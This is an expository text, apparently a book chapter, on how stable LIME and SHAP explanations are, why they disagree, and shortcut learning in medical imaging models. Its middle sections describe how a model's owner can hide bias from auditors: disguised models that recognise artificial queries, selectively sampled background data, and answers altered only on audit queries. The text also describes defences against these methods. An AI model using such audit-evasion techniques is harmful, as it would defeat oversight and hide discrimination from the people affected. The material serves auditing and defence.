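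LIME and Kernel SHAP query the model on a random selection of altered copies, so each run uses different copies. In the loan example, suppose each copy keeps each of the applicant's features with a probability of one half, and all copies count equally. The best linear surrogate then misses every score by 5 points. These misses don't quite cancel out in a random sample, so income's weight varies around 40 with a standard deviation of about 10/√N points, where N is the number of copies. That is 1 point with 100 copies and 0.14 with 5,000. If the model were linear, the surrogate could fit every copy exactly and every run would give the same weights.

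With more features, sampling error can change which ones appear in the explanation. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues built an artificial dataset with eight features, divided into six regions. In each region, a rule based on three of the features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region, and recorded the top three features each time. The top three varied between runs. But when they used LIME to explain a text classifier's prediction for one post about cryptography, all 100 runs chose the same three words.

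*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured this noise for both methods by repeatedly explaining a random forest's predictions for 120 people. The model was trained on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The median correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means the same order. The top three features usually stayed the same with either method. However, Kernel SHAP used about 60,000 model predictions (1,500 coalitions, each averaged over 40 background cases) and LIME used 5,000, so the comparison doesn't show that SHAP is steadier for the same amount of computing.

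### Settings

As the number of copies grows, LIME's weights approach fixed values, but those values depend on the settings. *Regional Explanations* describes Garreau and von Luxburg's result that, for linear models, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's slopes, but changing one parameter can reduce an important feature's weight to zero. Extra copies would then only make LIME return that misleading zero more consistently.

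An explanation also depends on how widely LIME spreads the altered copies. On Zhang and colleagues' artificial data, LIME with its default spread, which matches that of the training data, mostly picked out the features that divided the data into regions. When they cut the spread to a tenth of the default for a case in one region, LIME found the three features that set the label there.

For images, the user also chooses how to divide the picture into patches. Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME repeatedly on the same scanned pages and measured how well the patch rankings agreed:

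| How LIME divides the page | Average rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 |
| Blocks of text | 0.93 |
| Grid of 16 rectangles | 0.98 |

Agreement improved as the number of copies increased. It fell as the number of patches increased, because LIME then had to estimate more weights from the same number of copies.

SHAP's main setting is the background data. Interventional SHAP gave our applicant's income 22.5 points when half of all applicants had steady income and half, independently, had low debt. If the analyst uses only approved applicants as the background, and 80% of them have steady income and 80%, independently, have low debt, income gets 9.6 points. It gets fewer points because our applicant is now compared with approved applicants, among whom that income is less unusual.

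Even a random background adds error. If the analyst draws 40 of the original applicants at random, income's share varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Patel's experiment couldn't detect this variation because every run used the same 40 cases.

### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. For an input x with explanation e(x), they estimate

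L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum covers inputs x′ close to x. A large value means that a small change to the input can produce a large change in the explanation. The formula measures the worst nearby case, so it doesn't show how much a typical small change matters.

"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" (2018) applied LIME and SHAP to random forests trained on several standard datasets, and found pairs of nearly identical cases with very different explanations. When random noise was added to images of handwritten digits, a neural network's predicted probability barely changed, but LIME's explanation sometimes changed dramatically. The paper doesn't report how much LIME's explanation varies between runs on an unaltered digit, so part of the change may come from LIME's random sampling.

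The model can also cause explanations to differ. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that explanations, including SHAP's, have stronger stability guarantees when the model is smoother.

When a model is not smooth, an accurate explanation may have to change abruptly. Suppose a model scores applicants by their income or savings, whichever is larger, in thousands of dollars. One applicant has an income of 51 and savings of 50, and another has 50 and 51. Both score 51, but a tiny change in income affects only the first applicant's score, and a tiny change in savings affects only the second's. A version of LIME that samples exact amounts very close to each applicant should put the weight on income for the first and on savings for the second. SHAP with a baseline of zero barely changes, giving income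 26 and savings 25 for the first applicant, and 25 and 26 for the second.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved a related limit for C-LIME, a variant for continuous data. C-LIME's explanations can change no faster than the model's steepest slope divided by twice the spread of the altered copies. Halving the spread doubles this limit, so an analyst who narrows the neighbourhood to find the locally important features, as Zhang and colleagues did, may get explanations that vary more between similar cases.

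How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer debugging a model may want to see its erratic behaviour. Someone studying the process that the model imitates needs an explanation that ignores that behaviour, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

Routine data preparation can change an input as well. Patel kept his random forest fixed but replaced each person's age with a representative age for their band, using three, five or ten bands. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 became 29. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. For 94%, the class stayed the same but age's SHAP value changed more than it did in nearly all reruns of SHAP. The median change was about 5% of the total credit, and the top three features usually stayed the same. In four of the six versions tested,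 LIME's value for age changed no more than it usually does between runs.

Banding ages barely changed the top three features, but it did change the figure for how much a person's age had counted. The new figure is not necessarily wrong. Patel shows that, for Kernel SHAP, banding is the same as explaining the original model with banded ages for both the person and the background cases, so some of the change is a correct response to different inputs. The experiment covers one feature of one dataset.

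### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. Almost all said that the numbers from different methods aren't directly comparable. They looked instead at the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

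Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four compare the top features in two explanations. Suppose one explanation of a loan score lists income (+), age (−), low debt (+) and home (+), while another lists income (+), age (+), home (+) and years in job (+).

| Measure | Requirement for a feature to count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | It is in both lists | 3/4 |
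| Rank agreement | It is in both lists at the same position | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | It is in both lists with the same sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | It has the same position and sign | 1/4 |

The other two measures compare the order of a chosen set of features in two explanations. Rank correlation compares the whole order, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

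The study compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets: records of 4,937 criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending; records of 1,000 German loan applicants; news articles; and photographs. It used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so random sampling can't account for most of the disagreement.

For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in somewhat opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

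Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. COMPAS has only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average, and high feature agreement there means little. Rank agreement, by contrast, is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word out of position. Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with less strict versions of the measures.

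On the tables of data, the gradient methods formed two pairs. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed, as we should expect. Suppose a score is twice a person's income, plus their savings, with an income of 10 and savings of 50. The gradients are 2 for income and 1 for savings, so income ranks first for the effect of one more dollar. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives contributions of 20 and 50, so savings ranks first for its share of the score.

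Two methods that look different can also measure the same thing. Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation on average when they use the same distribution of altered copies.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews, five pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network. They had chosen pairs that disagreed strongly and asked which explanation each person would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the method that multiplies gradients by feature values in only 7%.

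A third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition. About a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who encountered such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, such as "picking their favorite method".

Choosing an explanation by intuition is particularly risky when the purpose is to find faults. The explanation that listed "Posting" as evidence of atheism was useful because it was surprising, and an analyst who preferred a more plausible list would have missed the problem.

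Measuring an explanation's accuracy directly would be better, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many competing measures of accuracy too. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That can't help explain a model already in use, and two methods can agree on a misleading answer.

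### Making LIME more stable

The simplest solution is to make more copies, which requires more model queries. Fixing the random seed also makes LIME repeatable, but it only hides the sampling error by repeating the same random choices.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) provides two measures of the remaining error, both calculated by running LIME several times on the same input. The Variables Stability Index measures how consistently the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures how similar each feature's weights are across runs. Both range from 0 to 1. Runs that always select income but give it very different weights would score well on the first index and badly on the second. Widening the neighbourhood usually makes the weights more stable because more copies count, but it also makes the explanation less local.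 *OptiLIME* (2020) is a method for finding the highest stability at which the surrogate still fits the model well near the input.

Other variants change how LIME samples or fits the surrogate:

- S-LIME, by Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), uses a statistical test to decide whether more copies could change which feature LIME selects next, and adds copies if so. When two features are almost equally important, this can take many queries.
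- BayLIME, by Zhao and colleagues (2021), combines the sampled copies with prior beliefs about the weights. A strong prior makes the runs agree more, but if it is wrong, they agree on a biased answer.
- Slack, Hilgard, Singh and Lakkaraju (2021) developed versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP that give each weight a credible interval, a range that probably contains it. They can also estimate how many copies a narrower interval would need. The intervals don't cover the choice of neighbourhood or background data.
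- GLIME, by Tan, Tian and Li (2023), draws more of its copies from close to the input, so that fewer queries go to copies that hardly count. The user still has to choose what counts as close.

### Repeatable explanations can still be wrong

Tree SHAP returns the same shares every time if the model, background data and mode stay the same. But exact Shapley values can credit features that are irrelevant to a prediction. *Regional Explanations* measures how often this happens in artificial models with independent features.

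The simplest experiment in the R-LOCO paper used a model with six features, one of which determines which of two pairs of other features the model adds up. Excluding that switch, on average only 41% of the two features that Shapley values ranked highest belonged to the pair in use. The figure was 53% for LIME and 50% for a single ranking for the whole model. R-LOCO, which averages feature importance over groups of cases where removing each feature has a similar effect on the error, reached 97%, but only 67% on a model with more complex interactions.

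The test counts any credit given to the unused pair as an error. This is a fair criticism of reading SHAP's top features as the ones the model used for this prediction, but not of SHAP as a comparison with the background.

Stability was also a poor guide to accuracy in Telnoff and colleagues' tests. The 16-part grid gave the most repeatable explanations, but the network's confidence recovered faster with text blocks when the researchers restored patches to a blank page in order of importance. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared explanations with the known workings of simple models. LIME was the least stable of the three methods tested but the most accurate on two measures.

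### When disagreement is a fault

Two LIME runs with the same settings should agree. If they differ enough to change the main reasons, the analyst needs more altered copies of the input or a better sampling method. Kernel SHAP and interventional Tree SHAP should also agree, apart from sampling error, if they use the same background and explain the same output. A larger gap suggests a mistake, such as explaining a probability with one method and log odds with the other.

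LIME and SHAP explanations, by contrast, don't have to match. For the original loan applicant, LIME with a very narrow kernel showed that she would lose 50 points if only her income changed and 30 if only her low debt did. SHAP with a baseline of zero divided her 60-point lead between the two features, with 40 points for income and 20 for low debt. Averaging the two lists would give 45 and 25, which are neither the losses from changing one feature nor shares that add up to her lead.

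One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Running the model once more without the bankruptcy would show whether removing it would help this applicant.

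## When the model's owner has reason to mislead

LIME and SHAP can disagree about a loan refusal even when everyone wants an accurate explanation, and a lender under investigation for discrimination may not want one. The lender controls the model that the auditor queries, and it often supplies SHAP's background data or computes the explanations itself.

An explanation that gives race no credit shows only how the model treats altered copies of real cases. To conclude that race played no part in real decisions, an auditor must also assume that the model treats real people the same way. That assumption can fail by accident, as it did with the bonus for home owners without steady income, and a dishonest owner can make it fail on purpose.

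### Disguised models

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's owner can hide its bias from both methods by having it apply a biased rule to real cases and a harmless one to queries that look artificial. The co-authors include Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, and they thank Scott Lundberg for discussions.

They used COMPAS records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, crime statistics for 1,994 US communities, and files on 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased rule for COMPAS labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, and the one for loans used only gender. The table shows how often another feature displaced race or gender as the most important in cases held back for testing. The last column shows how often the model disguised to fool SHAP still made the same decision as the biased rule.

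| Data | Displaced in LIME | Displaced in SHAP | Same decision as the biased rule (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For the COMPAS and communities datasets, a random number unrelated to race ranked first among the features. In one COMPAS case, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the random number received a weight of 0.42.

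SHAP was somewhat harder to fool because its shares must add up to a fixed total. This tends to spread credit over several features when none stands out. When the harmless rule used two random numbers instead of one, race lost first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities.

Disguising a model from SHAP also made it depart from the biased rule in 9% to 25% of real cases, presumably because it misclassified them as test queries. This happened most often on the community data, where the disguise worked every time. The models disguised from LIME matched the biased rule in every case.

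An auditor gained nothing by changing LIME's kernel width or the number of reference cases in SHAP's background. Switching methods did help, because models disguised to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models disguised to fool SHAP fooled LIME to varying degrees. An auditor should therefore run both methods and not announce which ones it is using.

The experiment shows that a model can discriminate to an extreme degree and still produce an innocuous attribution. It is weaker evidence about a realistic biased lender, whose discrimination would be subtler and mixed with legitimate reasons. The rules were also so crude that counting the COMPAS model's decisions by race would have exposed it immediately.

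### Choosing the data or the explanation

An owner can also mislead an auditor without disguising the model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) produced a readable substitute for a model of census incomes. The substitute agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases but showed a gap between men and women of 5.8 percentage points instead of 13. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) changed only which background cases the auditor received. This cut the sensitive feature's SHAP credit by a median of about 90% on two datasets and 50% on two others, and the samples still passed the auditor's statistical checks.

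The simplest way to mislead is to pick the most convenient of several explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, and leave out that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. Both statements might be true, so checking the one she received would not reveal the bias.

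These works report experiments and hypothetical cases, not companies caught deceiving customers or auditors, so they give little evidence of how often such deception happens. The title of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, refers to Volkswagen's use of software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. A disguised model would leave similar evidence in its code for an employee or a court to find. Choosing a convenient explanation leaves much less evidence, so it is probably the greater practical risk.

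### Repairing LIME and SHAP

If disguised models work by recognising artificial queries, one defence is to make the queries more realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the usual altered copies with cases from data generators, programs that learn the patterns in a dataset and produce similar new cases. They tested three generators and also trained the disguised models on generated cases, which made the test more demanding.

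Two of the generators made LIME much harder to fool on the COMPAS and loan data, but not on the community data. The community data has 100 features, many of them shares of one population that must add up to a whole. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja believe that the generators missed such constraints while the disguised models learned them. The third generator made LIME easier to fool, probably because of poorly chosen settings. SHAP did best with a generator built from random trees, but remained easier to fool than the improved LIME. The older sampling method that Štrumbelj and Kononenko developed at the same university was fairly hard to fool without changes.

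This defence requires the training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee inspectors access to it. But if the owner chooses which part to hand over, it can mislead inspectors just as it can by choosing SHAP's background data. Realistic copies can also make a model appear to use race when it uses only features correlated with race. Because the copies preserve those correlations, SHAP may credit race, as its conditional version does. In tests on undisguised models, the new sampling barely changed SHAP's shares but changed LIME's weights considerably.

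Carmichael and Scheirer (*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, 2022) keep the artificial copies and use them to look for inconsistent answers. The auditor collects realistic cases, records the model's decisions on them, and compares its decision on each altered copy with those on the most similar realistic cases. If the model labels a copy low-risk but labels nearly all similar defendants high-risk, the answer is suspicious. A high overall inconsistency score suggests a disguise. The auditor can then discard the suspicious copies and run LIME or SHAP on the rest to recover the hidden explanation.

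They tried this on the same three datasets. With SHAP, undisguised models scored at most 0.00 and disguised ones at least 0.12, so almost any threshold in between would have separated them. With LIME, the highest undisguised score was 0.11 and the lowest disguised score was 0.12, so only a threshold in that narrow gap separated all the models correctly. A real auditor would have to choose the threshold without knowing which models were disguised. All the models tested followed simple rules, and a complicated undisguised model might also behave oddly on artificial copies and score higher.

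The auditor needs to make many queries and to get realistic cases from a source other than the owner. Such cases can be expensive to obtain. Carmichael and Scheirer advise spreading the queries out so that the owner does not notice the audit. They did not test a model that deceives only occasionally, and they cite earlier work showing that infrequent manipulation is hard to detect.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS result in *SHLIME*, then tried combining LIME and SHAP by multiplying each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP share. The model's owner only has to answer more queries. They report that race stayed at the top of the combined ranking against better disguises than either method could withstand alone, and that performance then declined gradually.

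The test favoured the combination, because each disguised model was designed to fool either LIME or SHAP. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build one to fool SHLIME, as an owner who expected SHLIME would. Multiplication is also a questionable way to combine the scores. If either method gives race a score of zero, the product is zero whatever the other method found. Two negative scores give a positive product, so the result no longer shows whether a feature counted for or against the person.

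### Counting outcomes by group

Auditors can also compare how often the model decides in favour of each group, without using attributions. They need to know each person's group and the model's decision, but not how the model works. Neither a selective background nor a misleading explanation changes this comparison. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues simulate, the auditor finds a gap between the groups before turning to SHAP.

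The auditor turns to SHAP because the gap alone does not show what caused it. Laberge and colleagues give the example of hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. If employers hire on height and muscle mass, men will get more of the jobs even if the model ignores sex. A company can offer this defence whether or not it is true, and a low SHAP share for sex seems to confirm it. The company therefore gains most from manipulating the attribution when the auditor relies on it to check this defence.

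The count is reliable only if the decisions behind it are. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that an owner who recognises the audit queries may need to change only a few answers. The number grows with the gap to be hidden and the size of the smaller group. Suppose an audit covers 900 men and 100 women, the model approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women, and the auditor tolerates a gap of 5 points. The owner can pass by changing 15 refusals of women into approvals, which is 1.5% of all the answers. With 500 people in each group, the owner would have to change 75.

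One countermeasure is to include check queries whose true answers the auditor knows. If five of the 100 women are check queries and the owner changes 15 women's answers at random, there is a 44% chance that it changes none of the five. With 20 check queries, the chance that it changes none of them falls to about 3%. The auditor must get the true answers from a source outside the audit, such as decision letters that customers have kept, and the owner must be unable to tell which queries are checks.

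*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) surveys other defences, including hiding the audit cases in a larger set and using cryptographic proofs of fairness. It warns that proving the computation was correct does not prove that the answers used in it were the model's real answers.

### The access an audit needs

An auditor who can only query a model cannot establish that it treats real people the same way as test cases. Better access can resolve much of this uncertainty, though the auditor needs different records for different questions.

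Decision logs, the stored inputs and outputs of past cases, are the most direct evidence of how the model treated real people. An auditor can use them to count outcomes by group without relying on answers given during the audit, provided the owner has not removed or altered any entries. The auditor can check for such changes by comparing a sample of entries with the letters customers received. The auditor can also resubmit logged cases. If the answers differ from those in the log, the owner has changed the model since or is answering the auditor differently.

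The auditor can then change only the race in each logged case and run the case again. Most of the changed cases would still look real, so this test would probably expose the crude COMPAS model's use of race. A model that used postcodes in place of race would pass the test, but the count by group would still show the gap.

In the simulated audit, the company disclosed the model's outputs for everyone but the full inputs only for the cases it had picked for the background sample. An auditor with all the records could prevent this selection by drawing the sample at random, or at least by giving the company a list of randomly chosen case numbers to supply.

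With a copy of the model's weights, the auditor can run as many queries as necessary without the owner watching. But a model that disguises its behavior when inputs look artificial will do so on the auditor's computer too. The auditor also has to check the surrounding code for a part that sorts queries, and confirm that the company uses the same version for its customers.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what auditors can catch at different levels of disclosure. Auditors cannot tell from queries that a developer has edited a trained model's weights by hand, but they can tell from the training data and code together. The paper assumes that developers will describe their work vaguely but not forge documents or outputs, because the penalties for forgery would be severe. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) notes that access to a model's internals is often unrealistic. This seriously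 limits journalists and outside researchers, but is less of a problem for a supervisor that can compel disclosure.

An auditor with full access to the final model still cannot see one kind of manipulation. A developer can train many models of similar accuracy and keep the one that best suits its purposes. Nobody has edited the weights, and an auditor who repeats the training with the same data and code will get the same model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* concludes that this selection can escape most levels of audit if the developer does not fully disclose its search. To detect the selection, an auditor would need a record of every model the developer trained, including those it rejected, and some assurance that the record was complete.

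## Finding shortcuts in medical models

A model can also mislead its developers without anyone intending it, if it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Medical images offer many shortcuts because hospitals use different scanners and position patients and mark X-rays differently.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave and Janizek worked in Su-In Lee's laboratory, where Lundberg had developed SHAP. A journal version followed in 2021.

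### COVID-19 models that recognised the source

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce early in the pandemic, so many research groups took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the two collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Techniques that train a model to ignore where an image came from can't help here, because the model would have to ignore the diagnosis too.

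The groups had mostly published instructions for building their models, not the trained models themselves. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that the same instructions can produce a range of models because training is partly random. The team therefore built a representative model, varied it, and eventually audited hundreds of versions. It used two datasets:

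| Dataset | Negative X-rays | X-rays from COVID-19 collections |
|---|---|---|
| I | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408, mostly from figures in publications and from websites (312 positive) |
| II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region (all positive) |

Dataset I followed the approach of the published models. Dataset II was meant to be a fairer test because both of its collections came from the same region and were published by the same research team.

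DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on Dataset I averaged 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but only 0.76 on Dataset II. Models trained on Dataset II fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on Dataset I. In each case, the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The Allen School (2021) describes this as accuracy falling by half, which is true of that advantage but not of the AUC.

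The drop could have other causes. The team also tried simpler models, which might have learned fewer shortcuts, but they did no better. The two datasets also defined the disease differently. Images chosen for publication probably showed visible signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish X-rays were labeled using laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. When the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease, the AUC on the Spanish images was 0.74, still far below the 0.973 on held-out images from the same source as the training data.

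### What expected gradients highlighted

The fall in AUC showed that something was wrong but not which parts of the images were responsible. To find them, the team used expected gradients, a method related to SHAP for models whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs. It gives pixel i the share

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here x is the X-ray, x′ is a random background image, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images in the proportion α and measures how fast the model's output changes with pixel i. It then multiplies this rate by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images, and averages the result over many backgrounds and blends. With only one background image, the method is the same as Integrated Gradients.

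If income and debt in the original loan model could take values between 0 and 1, expected gradients, with the original applicants as the background, would give our applicant's income 22.5 points and her low debt 12.5. These are the same shares that interventional SHAP gave. The two methods can differ on more complicated models, such as the cube of the sum of two features.

The team used COVID-negative training images as the background, so each map showed what separated an X-ray from the negative ones. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections. Other highlighted areas included the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the images taken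 from publications. In one positive image, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs. In another, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues say they preferred this family of methods partly because it is guaranteed to credit important pixels and not unimportant ones. That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, a feature that the model uses can still get zero credit. A map also shows which pixels get credit but not why. A highlighted diaphragm could reflect the patient's position, the exposure of the film or a real sign of illness.

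### Testing the suspects

The team therefore swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and ran the model again. The negative patient's predicted chance of having COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. The positive patient's chance fell from over 99.99% to 98.8%, so the marker mattered there too, but the rest of the image was enough to keep the prediction positive.

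Replacing any part of an image can change a model's score, so the team compared these changes with the effects of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random swap lowered the positive patient's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative patient's score more.

The maps also suggested that shoulder position mattered, because the shoulders tended to be higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders in a negative patient's image to the top corners raised the predicted chance from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect when moved to the same corners.

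These edits are better evidence than the maps because they measure how a particular change affects the output. But the detailed examples come from a few images, so they show that the model can use a marker, but not how much its overall performance depends on markers.

The team also trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The networks changed the density of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The COVID-19 models usually assigned the altered images to the new class, so the changes included most of what the models relied on. This result does not show how much the lungs and the markers each contributed.

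The audit also found a weakness in testing a model at another hospital. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or the reverse, worked almost as well on the other dataset, with AUCs of at least 0.949. If men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals, a COVID-19 model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, since about half of that performance disappeared on outside images, but they did not measure how much of the remainder came from shortcuts that both datasets shared.

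The faulty models probably did little practical damage. The Allen School reports that several hospitals had deployed at least one of them, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Generated images and skin cancer

Lee's laboratory relied more heavily on generated images in a 2023 audit of five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. DeGrave and his co-authors generated versions of each photograph that changed the classifier's prediction, and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers used some of the same features as dermatologists, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. They also used the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

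Colour balance is a property of the whole picture, like the sepia tone that LIME could not explain, so it would be hard to show on a map of important pixels. Viewing two versions of the photograph side by side makes the change visible. But the generator may change several things at once, so a doctor still has to decide which differences matter medically, and someone has to test which changed the prediction.

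### Patient records

Attributions should be easier to check in a table of patient records, because each one belongs to a named column. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, and one column records whether a doctor has ordered the antibiotics used to treat it. That column leaks the doctor's diagnosis into the model. A SHAP summary plot would probably rank the column near the top, and a doctor would recognise the problem from its name.

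The best-known shortcut in patient records comes from a 2015 study cited in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical researchers. A model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications. They did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used these predictions to decide who needed intensive treatment might have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

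The researchers found the pattern with models simple enough to read, before LIME or SHAP existed, though the case is often used to argue for explanation methods. SHAP could have shown a negative share for asthma, which a doctor would have found strange. But if the developers had deleted the asthma column, the model could have learned the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions. SHAP would then have divided the credit among several drugs, and perhaps none would have looked suspicious alone.

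SHAP has exposed a real fault in hospital data in at least one case, the monitoring experiment by Lundberg and colleagues. However, it was used to explain the model's errors rather than its predictions.

### Warning of low oxygen during surgery

Explanations can also help doctors use a model that works. Lundberg and his co-authors used minute-by-minute records of more than 50,000 operations to build Prescience, the system that predicts low blood oxygen during surgery. It shows the anaesthetist the predicted risk and the factors that raise or lower it, such as the patient's weight or a ventilator setting.

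In a 2018 study, anaesthetists predicted these events from recorded operations more accurately with Prescience than without it. Lundberg and his co-authors estimated that if anaesthetists anticipate 15% of such events, they could anticipate 30% with the system's help. The researchers also noted that many of the events were associated with factors a doctor could change.

The 30% is a projection from recorded cases, so it does not show that patients had fewer dangerous episodes. The anaesthetists also received the risk score and the reasons for it together, so the comparison cannot show how much the explanations added. The risk score alone might have produced much of the improvement.

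### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the COVID-19 audit, the researchers knew what to look for. According to the Allen School, they suspected before they began that the way other groups had assembled their data would encourage shortcuts. An earlier study had found that a model could detect pneumonia from differences in the text on X-rays, so the markers were an obvious place to look. DeGrave and Janizek were training as doctors and knew that radiologists don't diagnose COVID-19 from the diaphragm. They also had a second dataset on which the models failed.

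Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without that advance knowledge. They planted shortcuts in three sets of images: X-rays of children's hands, which a model uses to estimate bone maturity; X-rays of knees; and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it appeared only in images of one class. In one version, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty.

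To check whether each model had learned the shortcut, they then added it to images of other classes. They counted a model as flawed if this switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class paired with the shortcut, and as sound if none of the three shortcuts switched more than 10%.

The study tested four gradient-based attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, the basis of expected gradients. It also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and influence functions, which rank training examples by how much they affected a prediction. It did not include LIME or SHAP.

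To score the attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The results for Integrated Gradients and the hospital tag were:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, and a map that highlights only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Sound model on tagged images, and a map that highlights only the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
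| Flawed and sound models, both on untagged images | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row shows that the method can highlight a visible tag when the analyst already has tagged images to examine. But the second row shows that the maps also highlight the tag when the model does not rely on it, and for the dogs the two scores are almost the same. An analyst who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little idea whether the model was flawed. This is a strong reason to edit the image and run the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the laterality markers.

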